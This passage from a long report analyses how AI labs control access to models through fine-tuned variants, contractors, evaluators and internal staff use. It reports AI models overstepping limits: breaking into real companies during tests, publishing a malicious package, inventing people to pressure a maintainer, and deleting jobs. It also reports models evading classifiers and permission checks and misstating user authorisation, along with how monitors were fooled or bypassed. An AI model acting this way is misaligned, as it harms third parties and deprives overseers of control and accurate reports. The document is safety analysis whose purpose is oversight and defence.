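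Microsoft's Frontier Tuning, which entered private preview in June 2026, makes retesting harder. It applies reinforcement learning to a company's workflows, and Microsoft says the system "improves continuously as it learns from each interaction". It can also draw on several models, from Microsoft and OpenAI, before returning one answer. Microsoft's announcement describes who may use the tuned models but does not describe any safety test of them. Laws have their own criteria for when a modified model counts as a new one. For a safety evaluation, the provider could freeze the weights at intervals, test the frozen version and let only that version answer users. Anything the system learned after that would not reach users until the next version had been tested.

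### One approved model, 1,000 variants

Customising a model may remove safeguards in its weights, but it leaves those outside the weights in place. A classifier that reads questions and answers can read a customised model's as easily as the original's, provided that the provider runs it on the customised model's traffic. OpenAI tells customers to call a customised model in the same way as a base model, which suggests that both go through the same checks. Microsoft says that it integrates its content filters and abuse detection with the OpenAI models it hosts, but doesn't mention customised models specifically. Customers can create their own filter configurations on Microsoft's service, so its filter on live traffic may be easier to alter than its test before deployment.

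If the model's refusals and the classifier each miss 5 per cent of prohibited requests, independently of each other, losing the refusals lets 20 times as many through, even if the classifier keeps working.

A provider with many customers has to decide how to divide its effort between testing variants and filtering their traffic. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reports that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens (pieces of text) through variants of those two models.

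Imagine that one approved model has 1,000 private variants, with these invented figures:

- Ten variants have lost their refusals, and nobody knows which.
- Each of the ten receives 100 prohibited requests a month and would answer all of them.
- A safety test catches a weak variant 90 per cent of the time and wrongly fails 2 per cent of sound ones.
- A shared classifier catches 95 per cent of prohibited exchanges on every variant.

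The sound variants still refuse, so the comparison leaves them out. On average, the results are:

| Approach | Tests | Weak variants left in service | Prohibited answers a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No checks | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Test a random 100 | 100 | 9.1 | 910 |
| Test all 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Shared classifier only | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Test all, plus classifier | 1,000 | 1 | 5 |

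Sampling does badly because it leaves most weak variants untested. It has about a 39 per cent chance of finding none of them. Even if the test were perfect and all 100 sampled variants passed, the provider could be 95 per cent confident only that at most about 28 of the 1,000 were weak. A customer who deliberately weakened a variant would have a nine in ten chance of avoiding the test.

Testing every variant does far better, but the chance of catching all ten weak ones is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The test would also wrongly block about 20 sound variants. If every customer retrained once a month, the provider would need 12,000 tests a year. Automated tests could handle that volume, but evaluations that need biologists or professional hackers could not.

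The shared classifier outperforms testing here only because 95 per cent is higher than 90. Its more dependable advantage is that it covers a new variant from the first request, with no extra work. It also blocks some harmless requests, but this affects all customers only slightly, while a failed test stops one customer's project entirely.

All of these figures hold only if the test covers the refusals that the variants have lost. If the ten variants had lost their refusals only in biology, and the test contained no biology questions, testing all 1,000 would leave all ten in service. A classifier limited to the same categories would miss them too. Microsoft's standard filter models, for instance, look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Sampling may therefore be more useful for finding out what a cheap test misses. The provider could run the cheap test on every variant and have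 experts examine a random few in depth.

Because the classifier covers all fine-tuned models, its failures are also worse. If one wrong setting turned it off for all of them, a provider that relied on it alone would go from 50 prohibited answers a month to 1,000, while a provider that had also tested every variant would go from 5 to 100.

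## Contractors, partners and outside evaluators

Labs also give their models to people who are neither staff nor ordinary customers. Contractors rate answers, security teams at other companies look for software flaws, and outside evaluators measure what a new model can do. These people often get a model before the public does, and some use it with safeguards turned off. The lab usually has less control over these paths than over its own API, because another company hires the contractors and an evaluator may run tests on its own machines.

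Some contractors rate a model's answers, and labs use this human feedback to train the model towards the kind of answer people prefer. These contractors may see versions that the public hasn't, but most don't need answers about weapons. The exceptions are red-teamers, whose job is to try to make the model misbehave.

Security teams need a model that will work on attacks, because finding a flaw in your own software takes much the same skill as finding one in someone else's. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could strengthen their security before a wider release. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reported that Mozilla had used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

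Evaluators want to know what the model can do without its safeguards. With its classifiers on, Fable 5 would have scored the same on a hacking test as a model that can't hack at all, so evaluators would have learned nothing about what someone who stole the weights could do.

### Eleven months without the filter

A wrong setting kept Anthropic's biological classifiers from running for the contractors who give feedback on Claude. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed it on 14 August 2026 in its Risk Report. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges on the human feedback platforms during that time.

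Anthropic meant the setting only for internal use. On the contractors' traffic, it switched off both the blocking and the record of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers got no alerts. The conversations stayed on file, but someone would have had to search them to find any such content.

An internal flag of this kind can be sensible, since researchers may need to see how the bare model answers. But whatever applied the flag to the contractors' traffic became part of the trusted base, and in effect so did every vendor's hiring process.

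Vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors. Anthropic wrote that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the less severe of Anthropic's two categories of chemical and biological risk, and it covers known weapons rather than new ones. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got hired at a vendor, for example as a red-teamer. That person could then have asked the model almost anything, because the vast majority of contractors could hold open-ended conversations with it.

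To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Who produced the transcript | Flagged | Read by staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | not stated |
| People doing deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
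| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few of the conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve peaceful or harmful ends.

The 62 transcripts are reassuring about ordinary contractors. The 378 matter more if Anthropic's footnote is right, because an impostor in a red-teaming job would routinely ask about pathogens and appear to be doing the job well. Finding nothing in a random 30 is still consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with up to about 34 bad transcripts among the 378. A few people could have read the other 348 in perhaps a week. If Sonnet 5 read only the human side of each conversation, as The Next Web's description suggests, it could have missed innocent-looking questions that drew harmful answers, which an output classifier is designed to catch.

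Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the reasoning is that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. But a contractor with 2,700 exchanges could have spread that interaction across many short conversations, and reviewers who read each transcript separately would not connect them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) objects that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two particular problems, so a single conversation could be enough.

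Neither objection is evidence that anything happened. Very few people try to build such weapons, and Anthropic's conclusion is probably right, though it depends on who happened to apply for the jobs.

Anthropic published an earlier Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open. It now writes that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. The omission matches the sixth row of the invented lab's table, where the lab left out its rating site. Unlike the invented lab, Anthropic had a working filter for that path, but the flag switched it off.

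The same reasoning that applied to the careful and careless labs with ten paths supports the company's inference that similar unknown gaps are now more likely. thezvi considers such gaps the right thing to worry about most. If somebody claimed to have got past the classifiers, thezvi would think there was a good chance they had bypassed them entirely, without any clever prompt.

### The contractors' key

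Anthropic's Risk Report describes a second failure on the same platforms. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, which they used to reach models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not get model weights or customer data. According to ai.rud.is, they went through the vendor environment rather than the production API.

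Quiroz-Gutierrez, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote on 23 April that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one. The group guessed where the model was by using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies training data. Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

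No source says whether these are the same event. Side by side, the two accounts look like this:

| | Anthropic's Risk Report | Press account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | a few contractors at vendors | a private group with at least one contractor |
| Means | platform flaw, then an API key | contractor's access, then a guess at the location |
| Route | vendor environment | vendor environment |
| Time with Mythos Preview | about two weeks | from announcement, earlier in April, until at least Bloomberg's report |
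| How Anthropic learned | outside tip in April | not stated |

The two accounts probably describe the same event. The month, the model and the route match, and the lengths of time are compatible. The accounts give different means of access, but these could be two parts of one method, since a person with a key still has to know what to ask for. It would also be odd for Anthropic to publish a long account of its failures and omit the one it had publicly said it was investigating. However, contractors abusing their own jobs are not quite the same people as a chat group with one contractor in it, and Anthropic could have redacted a second case. If there were two events, the same restricted model leaked through vendors' environments twice in a month.

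Either way, a key from a rating platform gave access to models that had nothing to do with the rating. Checking each request against the contractor's task would have blocked that access. The same flag may well have caused both the missing biological classifiers and the larger gap, since the platforms were the same, though neither of the two accounts of the Risk Report connects them. If the press account is right, knowing or guessing where Mythos Preview was helped people reach it when an access check should have stopped them.

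thezvi accepts that the contractors are unlikely to have used the model for biological weapons, and would worry much more about distillation. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because the approved companies together probably gave thousands of people access. His point applies to partners as well as contractors. "Forty companies" sounds like a short list, but each entry is a whole company's staff and its own security practices.

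### Break-ins during tests

Contractors and partners are people asking a model for things. In the evaluations, the model itself went out through the open path.

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic began reading the records of its own cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six led to break-ins, and all six involved environments from one partner, Irregular.

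The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find hidden text. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines had internet access, and neither company knew. The usual classifiers and monitoring were off. The models still had their safety training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions that Anthropic sometimes uses in tests.

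In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name online. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. It carried on even though its written reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real in all four runs.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python language, for the fictional company to install. PyPI's security removed it within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

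The third model was an internal research model that Anthropic has not named. It scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic had made contact with two of the three victims by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. So nobody at either end of the path detected the traffic for months. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

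### The search for further cases

In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target after it was unable to abort its task. This incident happened in January 2026, whereas the earliest case known until then dated from April.

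The first search missed it because Anthropic had used an AI agent to identify transcripts that might involve internet access, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which Anthropic had asked to do an independent review. The first search had the same weakness as the drawing test, because its reviewers examined every run on their list but the list was incomplete.

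Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. They included many evaluations that had nothing to do with hacking, training environments, and logs of agents that other agents had started. The search had two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). It passed on 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent.
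2. Claude then reviewed those 9.2 million.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others at least as severe. Starting from everything and narrowing down is a much better design than starting from a list of likely places. But finding all four known cases shows on its own, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the search catches more than about 47 per cent of such cases, and only if nobody had tuned it on those four.

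There is also reason to doubt Claude's reading of these transcripts. When Anthropic tested one of its ordinary monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. The wide search did find the incident, so it was less prone to this error, at least in that case.

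Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to behave as intended), because Claude had regularly described the real internet as part of the simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model said it believed. It had rerun the models from points within the transcripts, with the evidence edited. Making it clearer that the internet was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with its attack significantly less often when the text included clues that nobody had authorised it.

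In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30 per cent of the time. An evaluator who left the network open still could not rely on the newer models to decline.

### The UK institute's open connection

On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, disclosed a case in which it had deliberately given its agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which it can do as a trusted testing partner.

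AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of one hacking challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. If each run used one model, Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

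In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but in several cases this was only because a person was alert.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within an hour. The activity had begun on 25 July. The team caught it through general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran.

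This path is harder to classify than Irregular's under the definition of complete mediation. Someone with authority had opened the connection, so in one sense the policy allowed it. But AISI had approved internet access for downloading tools, and nothing checked whether the agents used it for that. As with fine-tuned variants, the old approval no longer fitted the model. AISI says the trade-off had been acceptable for earlier models and that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

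eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that OpenAI said the test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use", and that Anthropic said the prompts set no specific restrictions on how the models should use the internet. That is fair, but Anthropic's own prompts for Irregular's environments had not told Claude which systems were off limits either.

### What Anthropic now asks of evaluators

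Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents. It resumed them under a set of practices that it published on 31 August in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them, and says it follows them internally as well. Most of them answer something that had gone wrong that summer:

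| Practice | The failure it addresses |
| --- | --- |
| Run tests in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API, and verify this before every evaluation | Irregular's machines had internet access that nobody knew about |
| Have the model try to escape the sandbox first, under close supervision, and report if it succeeds | OpenAI's models had escaped through an unknown flaw |
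| Confirm that the task has a solution | some AISI prompts left the agent believing that no permitted solution existed |
| State which targets and actions are in scope, as instructions | Anthropic's prompts claimed that there was no internet and set no limits on targets |
| Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that leaves the scope | AISI noticed after three days, Anthropic after months |

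Evaluators should keep API keys outside the sandbox, where the model can't reach them. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its scope.

If a prompt says "You do not have internet access" and this turns out to be false, a model may conclude that the internet it has found is part of the exercise. "You should not access the internet" avoids this problem because it still applies even if the network turns out to be open. But the instruction is only text in the prompt, and the experiments with Mythos 5 suggest that some models may give it little weight. The closed network and the live monitor therefore have to provide most of the protection.

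These measures come fairly close to what Anderson asked for in controlling the model, because the sandbox boundary and the monitor sit outside the model and it holds no keys. They constrain the evaluator much less, because the evaluator builds the sandbox, runs the monitor and confirms that both work. Until July, Irregular would presumably have confirmed in good faith that its machines were offline. In September Anthropic described the practices as requirements that partners must meet before they run such models. That is firmer than a request, but someone still has to check that partners meet them.

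The lab could do some of that checking at its own API by issuing a key that works only for one model, on the dates of one evaluation, and from machines that have passed a network test. Such a key would also have been little use to the contractors in April.

### Which checks each group can do without

The case for letting evaluators turn off the classifiers is strong. After the incidents, Anthropic ran Fable 5's cyber classifiers over the transcripts of the first three cases. The classifiers would have blocked all three. They triggered on the instructions, within the first 7,000 tokens, because they correctly detected a hacking exercise. Leaving them on would therefore have prevented the tests as well as the break-ins.

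Labs also need the results of testing models without safeguards. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced groups with chemical or biological weapons, and nobody could establish that by testing a model that refuses to discuss them. Outside evaluation also uncovers problems that the lab would miss. thezvi reads the Risk Report as showing that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the rest of Anthropic's testing. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it was preparing transcripts for METR.

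These evaluations don't require an open network. Irregular's tests were supposed to run offline. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and it now requires a justification for giving an evaluation internet access. The monitors that Anthropic built after the incidents look for attempts to probe or leave the test environment, so they can let a model hack the practice target and stop it when it tries to reach a real one. They reliably caught the behaviour when Anthropic tested them on the incidents. An evaluator can therefore remove the check on content and still check where the model's actions go.

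Contractors are nearly the opposite case. They far outnumber the evaluators, and few of them need the classifiers off. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one applicant in 100,000 is looking for help with a weapon. Among 50,000 contractors, the chance of at least one such person is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

If only 500 red-teamers had unfiltered access, the figure would be about 0.005. The real figure would be higher, because a malicious applicant would aim for those jobs, but 500 people are few enough for a lab to vet properly. The lab can also give many of the others a fixed set of answers to rate, so they never ask the model their own questions.

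Tighter rules for evaluators can also make them less independent. A lab that can watch every run, halt it and cancel the key can see what an evaluator is looking for and stop a test whose results it won't like. Anthropic's pause in July and August was reasonable, but a lab could use the same power for worse reasons. The evaluator would keep more independence if it ran the live monitor and the lab checked only the network boundary. The lab would then have to trust the evaluator's monitoring, as it trusted Irregular's configuration.

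The companies that use Mythos 5 for defence are the hardest group to fit into this scheme. Like evaluators, they need the cyber classifiers off, but many of them also need the model to work on real systems, which a sealed sandbox would prevent. Anthropic's practices for evaluators did not cover these companies, and at the end of August Anthropic was still developing companion practices for partners with access to Mythos 5.

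## Internal use by staff

A lab's employees usually get its newest model before anyone else, often with fewer safeguards. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. During those weeks, a diagram of access paths based on Anthropic's products would have shown no route to the model.

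Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff "heavily" use an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, and that in August the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to sell. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), researchers use Model 2 to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work.

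Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depends on the test. thezvi reports that it leads by only 1.5 points on Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases. This code probably includes some of the software that filters customers' requests.

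### Two definitions of internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, but adds that the system must be doing real tasks rather than still being under development.

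*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) rejects the word "exclusively" in defining internal deployment because it would exclude models that a lab also sells. The paper counts a model as internally deployed if the lab uses it for "privileged tasks", which materially shape the lab's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. Examples are machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining core systems.

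The definitions disagree about some ordinary cases:

| Use inside the lab | Exclusive use | Privileged tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model 2 writes training software | covered | covered |
| Mythos 5 writes training software | left out | covered |
| An unreleased model drafts sales contracts | covered | left out |
| A public model drafts sales contracts | left out | left out |

Under the exclusive definition, Mythos Preview stopped being internally deployed on the day about 40 outside companies got access to it, although Anthropic's staff kept using it for the same work. Stix and colleagues have a partial reply. They count prompts and databases as part of a "system", so Mythos Preview with internal prompts might be a different system from the one the outside companies used. But if every change of prompt can create a new system, it becomes hard to count a lab's systems.

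The privileged-task definition leaves out some uses that worry Kwon and Casper, such as a company using a powerful unreleased model to analyse its users' private behaviour and keep them engaged. Such use could do a lot of harm without shaping any AI research.

Both meanings are too narrow for deciding whether a lab mediates every path, so this section uses the widest one, which is any use of a model for real work inside the company that built it. This includes even the public model drafting sales contracts, if staff reach it through a gateway with the filters off.

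### What staff can do that customers can't

Some employees use "helpful-only" models, which labs train to comply with any request. These models lack the trained refusals that protect the public path. If the internal path also has no classifiers, nothing on it screens requests.

Kwon and Casper also describe staff who can change a model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation), its behavioural guidelines and its connections to other tools. API customers write system prompts too, but they can't edit the lab's own settings. An employee who can edit those settings could tamper with the check. A badly written prompt can also make a model behave harmfully, even if the employee meant no harm.

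Internal models can have access to private code and be able to launch training runs. On the public path, an output classifier screens each answer before anyone sees it, but an internal agent's command may change the lab's own systems as soon as it runs, so the lab has to screen the command before then. A classifier trained to detect weapons advice won't detect a command that would delete a colleague's work.

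Models can also call other models, which weakens the account check. If one agent starts ten others, their requests may arrive under the name of a program, or of an engineer who is no longer at work. Kwon and Casper argue that no single checkpoint captures the combined risk once a system can call other systems, modify their code and start training runs.

### How Anthropic monitors internal agents

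Anthropic's main monitoring of its own staff's agents is offline, meaning that it reads transcripts after the model has acted. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, describes two monitors, both of them Claude models. One reads only what the agent produced, including its reasoning. The other reads the prompt as well. ai.rud.is gives these rates from the August Risk Report, which covers the period to mid-July:

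| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common agent scaffolds, with extended thinking | output only | all |
| Other tool use, with extended thinking | output only | 5% |
| Impactful actions from common coding scaffolds | prompt and output | 25% |
| Other tool use | prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

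An agent scaffold is the software that lets a model call tools and work over many steps. The rates apply to most internal users. The fuller monitor also reads whatever the output-only monitor flags.

Sampling 25 per cent of actions works better than it sounds, because agents take many steps. If a run has 20 impactful actions and the monitor samples each independently, the chance that it reads at least one is

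1 − 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.997.

At a rate of 0.2 per cent, the chance is only about 4 per cent.

A later stage discards most of the flags, and researchers read about 50 runs a week. This filtering can miss real problems. Twice, Mythos Preview mistakenly deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both deletions, but the later stage passed neither to a researcher, probably because Anthropic had designed it to look for more catastrophic behaviour.

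A METR employee spent three weeks attacking these monitors. About three-quarters of the medium-effort strategies failed against the newer version, but the best strategy got past it almost every time. None of the new weaknesses was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. thezvi first took this as good news, then realised it meant the worst weaknesses were known and still there.

Anthropic acknowledges that its system has "some simple ways to disable monitoring" and keeps the details out of the public report. It defends itself by saying that its models don't name these weaknesses when it asks them to guess. This offers some reassurance about the models, but none about an employee who helped build the monitors.

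Other controls act before any damage occurs. In April, people and a Claude model reviewed changes to Anthropic's shared codebases. The Claude reviewer looks mainly at infrastructure code, for security flaws and for changes that do something other than their stated purpose. It misses some of the researchers' code because they don't consistently merge it into the main codebase. Automatic tests also check particular security rules, such as whether traffic is blocked between two machines that shouldn't exchange it. A lab could use similar tests to catch new unmediated paths whenever someone changes its infrastructure.

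Anthropic runs its most autonomous internal agents either in sandboxes or with classifiers that can block an action. It thought Mythos Preview could probably bypass at least one of these safeguards. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring later caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

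On 31 August, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. It was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, so this could presumably still happen. Controls designed to prevent accidents may also not stop an employee who does it deliberately.

### Agents outside the monitoring

The August Risk Report describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and no monitor covered those either. One of these agents deleted a large number of jobs.

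Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but ai.rud.is notes that the company can't confirm this without a monitoring record. If the agent had read something it shouldn't have, nothing would have disappeared, and perhaps nobody would have found out.

Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks. But its offline monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use on its most sensitive clusters.

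METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives an outside assessment of whether internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Such a deployment would be a path that the lab had not set up. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

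METR got access to the models' raw reasoning and to information that the companies hadn't published. The companies could redact that information, though, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR announcing it.

### An engineer changes one line

Suppose an engineer at a lab has a script that asks a model to fix 500 small bugs each night. The script lets the model use tools but doesn't turn on extended thinking. One afternoon she edits one line so that the script uses the previous day's checkpoint of a model the lab is still training. Nobody has tested that checkpoint, and it may not reliably refuse harmful requests.

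If the lab has a shared inference service, the service loads the models and every internal program sends requests to it. If engineers have direct access to the cluster, her script can load the weights itself. The two arrangements catch very different things:

| Check | Shared inference service | Direct cluster access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | service identifies her | cluster login identifies her |
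| Permission for this checkpoint | service looks it up | her team may already have access to the files |
| Classifier | runs unless she has an exemption | runs only if her script calls it |
| Trained refusals | whatever the checkpoint has learned | the same |
| Log of prompts and answers | service keeps one | exists only if her script writes one |
| Offline monitor | reads a sample | has nothing to read |
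| Code review | happens only if she merges the change | the same |

Ideally, the shared service refuses to run an unregistered checkpoint, and she has to ask for it to be registered. If it is already registered, the script runs and the classifier checks each request, unless an exemption applies by mistake. The Next Web reported that this had happened with the internal-use flag on contractors' traffic.

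A home-made script like hers would fall into the 0.2 per cent row of Anthropic's July rates. If the monitor samples requests independently, the chance that it reads at least one of the 500 on the first night is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

It might well be a boring one, but the service has logged all 500, so someone who becomes suspicious a month later can read them.

If she accessed the model directly, the cluster's records would show that she ran a job, how many chips it used and when it finished, but they would look much the same whether she asked about software bugs or pathogens. The cluster login doesn't count as a mediator, for the same reason that the login page on the invented rating site didn't.

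A lab can't completely ban loading weights outside the shared service, because training jobs have to load them, and in reinforcement learning the model has to produce answers as part of its training. It could limit direct access to registered training jobs and require approval for everything else. Anthropic already requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights, and in 2026 it cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold them. These measures reduce the number of people who could do what the engineer did. In its August announcement, Anthropic did not specify whether its planned controls on internal inference would cover scripts that load weights directly.

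### Testing before staff get a model

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before giving its staff wider use of Mythos Preview as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. Long tasks on networked machines are hard to reproduce in a day of testing.

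Anthropic introduced Model 2 internally more gradually, starting in parts of the company with better controls. According to thezvi, Anthropic's reviews before internal use are still much shorter than those before a public release, consist mostly of discussions among key people, and rely largely on evidence from older checkpoints. Relying on older checkpoints has the same weakness as trusting the original model's test results after a customer has fine-tuned it.

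Safety testing for internal use varies between companies. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind about broad internal use of their models. One company said that outside safety tests came before such use, and another said that they came after. A third had finished only the tests for hacking, scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals its developers don't want) and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances).

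One company had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, while another required the same risk management effort as for external deployment. OpenAI said that models at or approaching the "Critical" level in its safety framework would need extra safeguards during development, whether or not it released them. It said it had no such models at the time.

The survey also asked about specific safeguards. Two companies restricted helpful-only models to staff with a legitimate research need, for a limited time. One logged all internal inputs and outputs and kept them for at least 30 days. None ticked the options for analysing all internal use for abnormal activity or monitoring it live, though two companies ticked nothing and answered in their own words.

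### Whether staff should have looser rules

Labs have decent reasons for treating staff differently from the public. They know who their employees are, control the machines those employees work on, and can fire employees who misuse a model. Some researchers need a helpful-only model for the same reason outside evaluators need the safeguards off.

Labs also care about speed. Stix and colleagues argue that automating AI researchers' work could let the leading company pull further ahead, so months of testing before each internal release would set a lab back. There is also a safety argument for early internal use, because Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's worst behaviour that way.

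The argument from known users is weaker than it used to be. It assumes that an employee is making the request, but in the cluster incident the problem came from agents that another agent had started. Knowing who employees are also doesn't make them trustworthy. Anthropic's security standard for its weights explicitly excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An Anthropic engineer with direct cluster access would probably meet that definition.

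Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model used internally for AI research could plant vulnerabilities in code or poison the training data of its successors. Those flaws would then reach customers in a later model, even if every public safeguard worked.

Outsiders are unlikely to notice problems with a model that only staff use. When a public model misbehaves, users complain and journalists write about it. Anthropic learned about the contractors' stolen key from an outside tip. Kwon and Casper point out that purely internal use produces no such signals. They contrast AI labs with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with access to live monitoring data.

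These arguments support relaxing some checks much more than others. A biology filter gets in the way of researchers studying biological risks, so switching it off for a few named people seems reasonable. Most engineers don't need unfiltered biology answers, so an exemption for all staff would be too broad. Logging barely slows anyone down, and it matters more inside the company than outside because there may be no other evidence that anything happened.

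### What outsiders could ask

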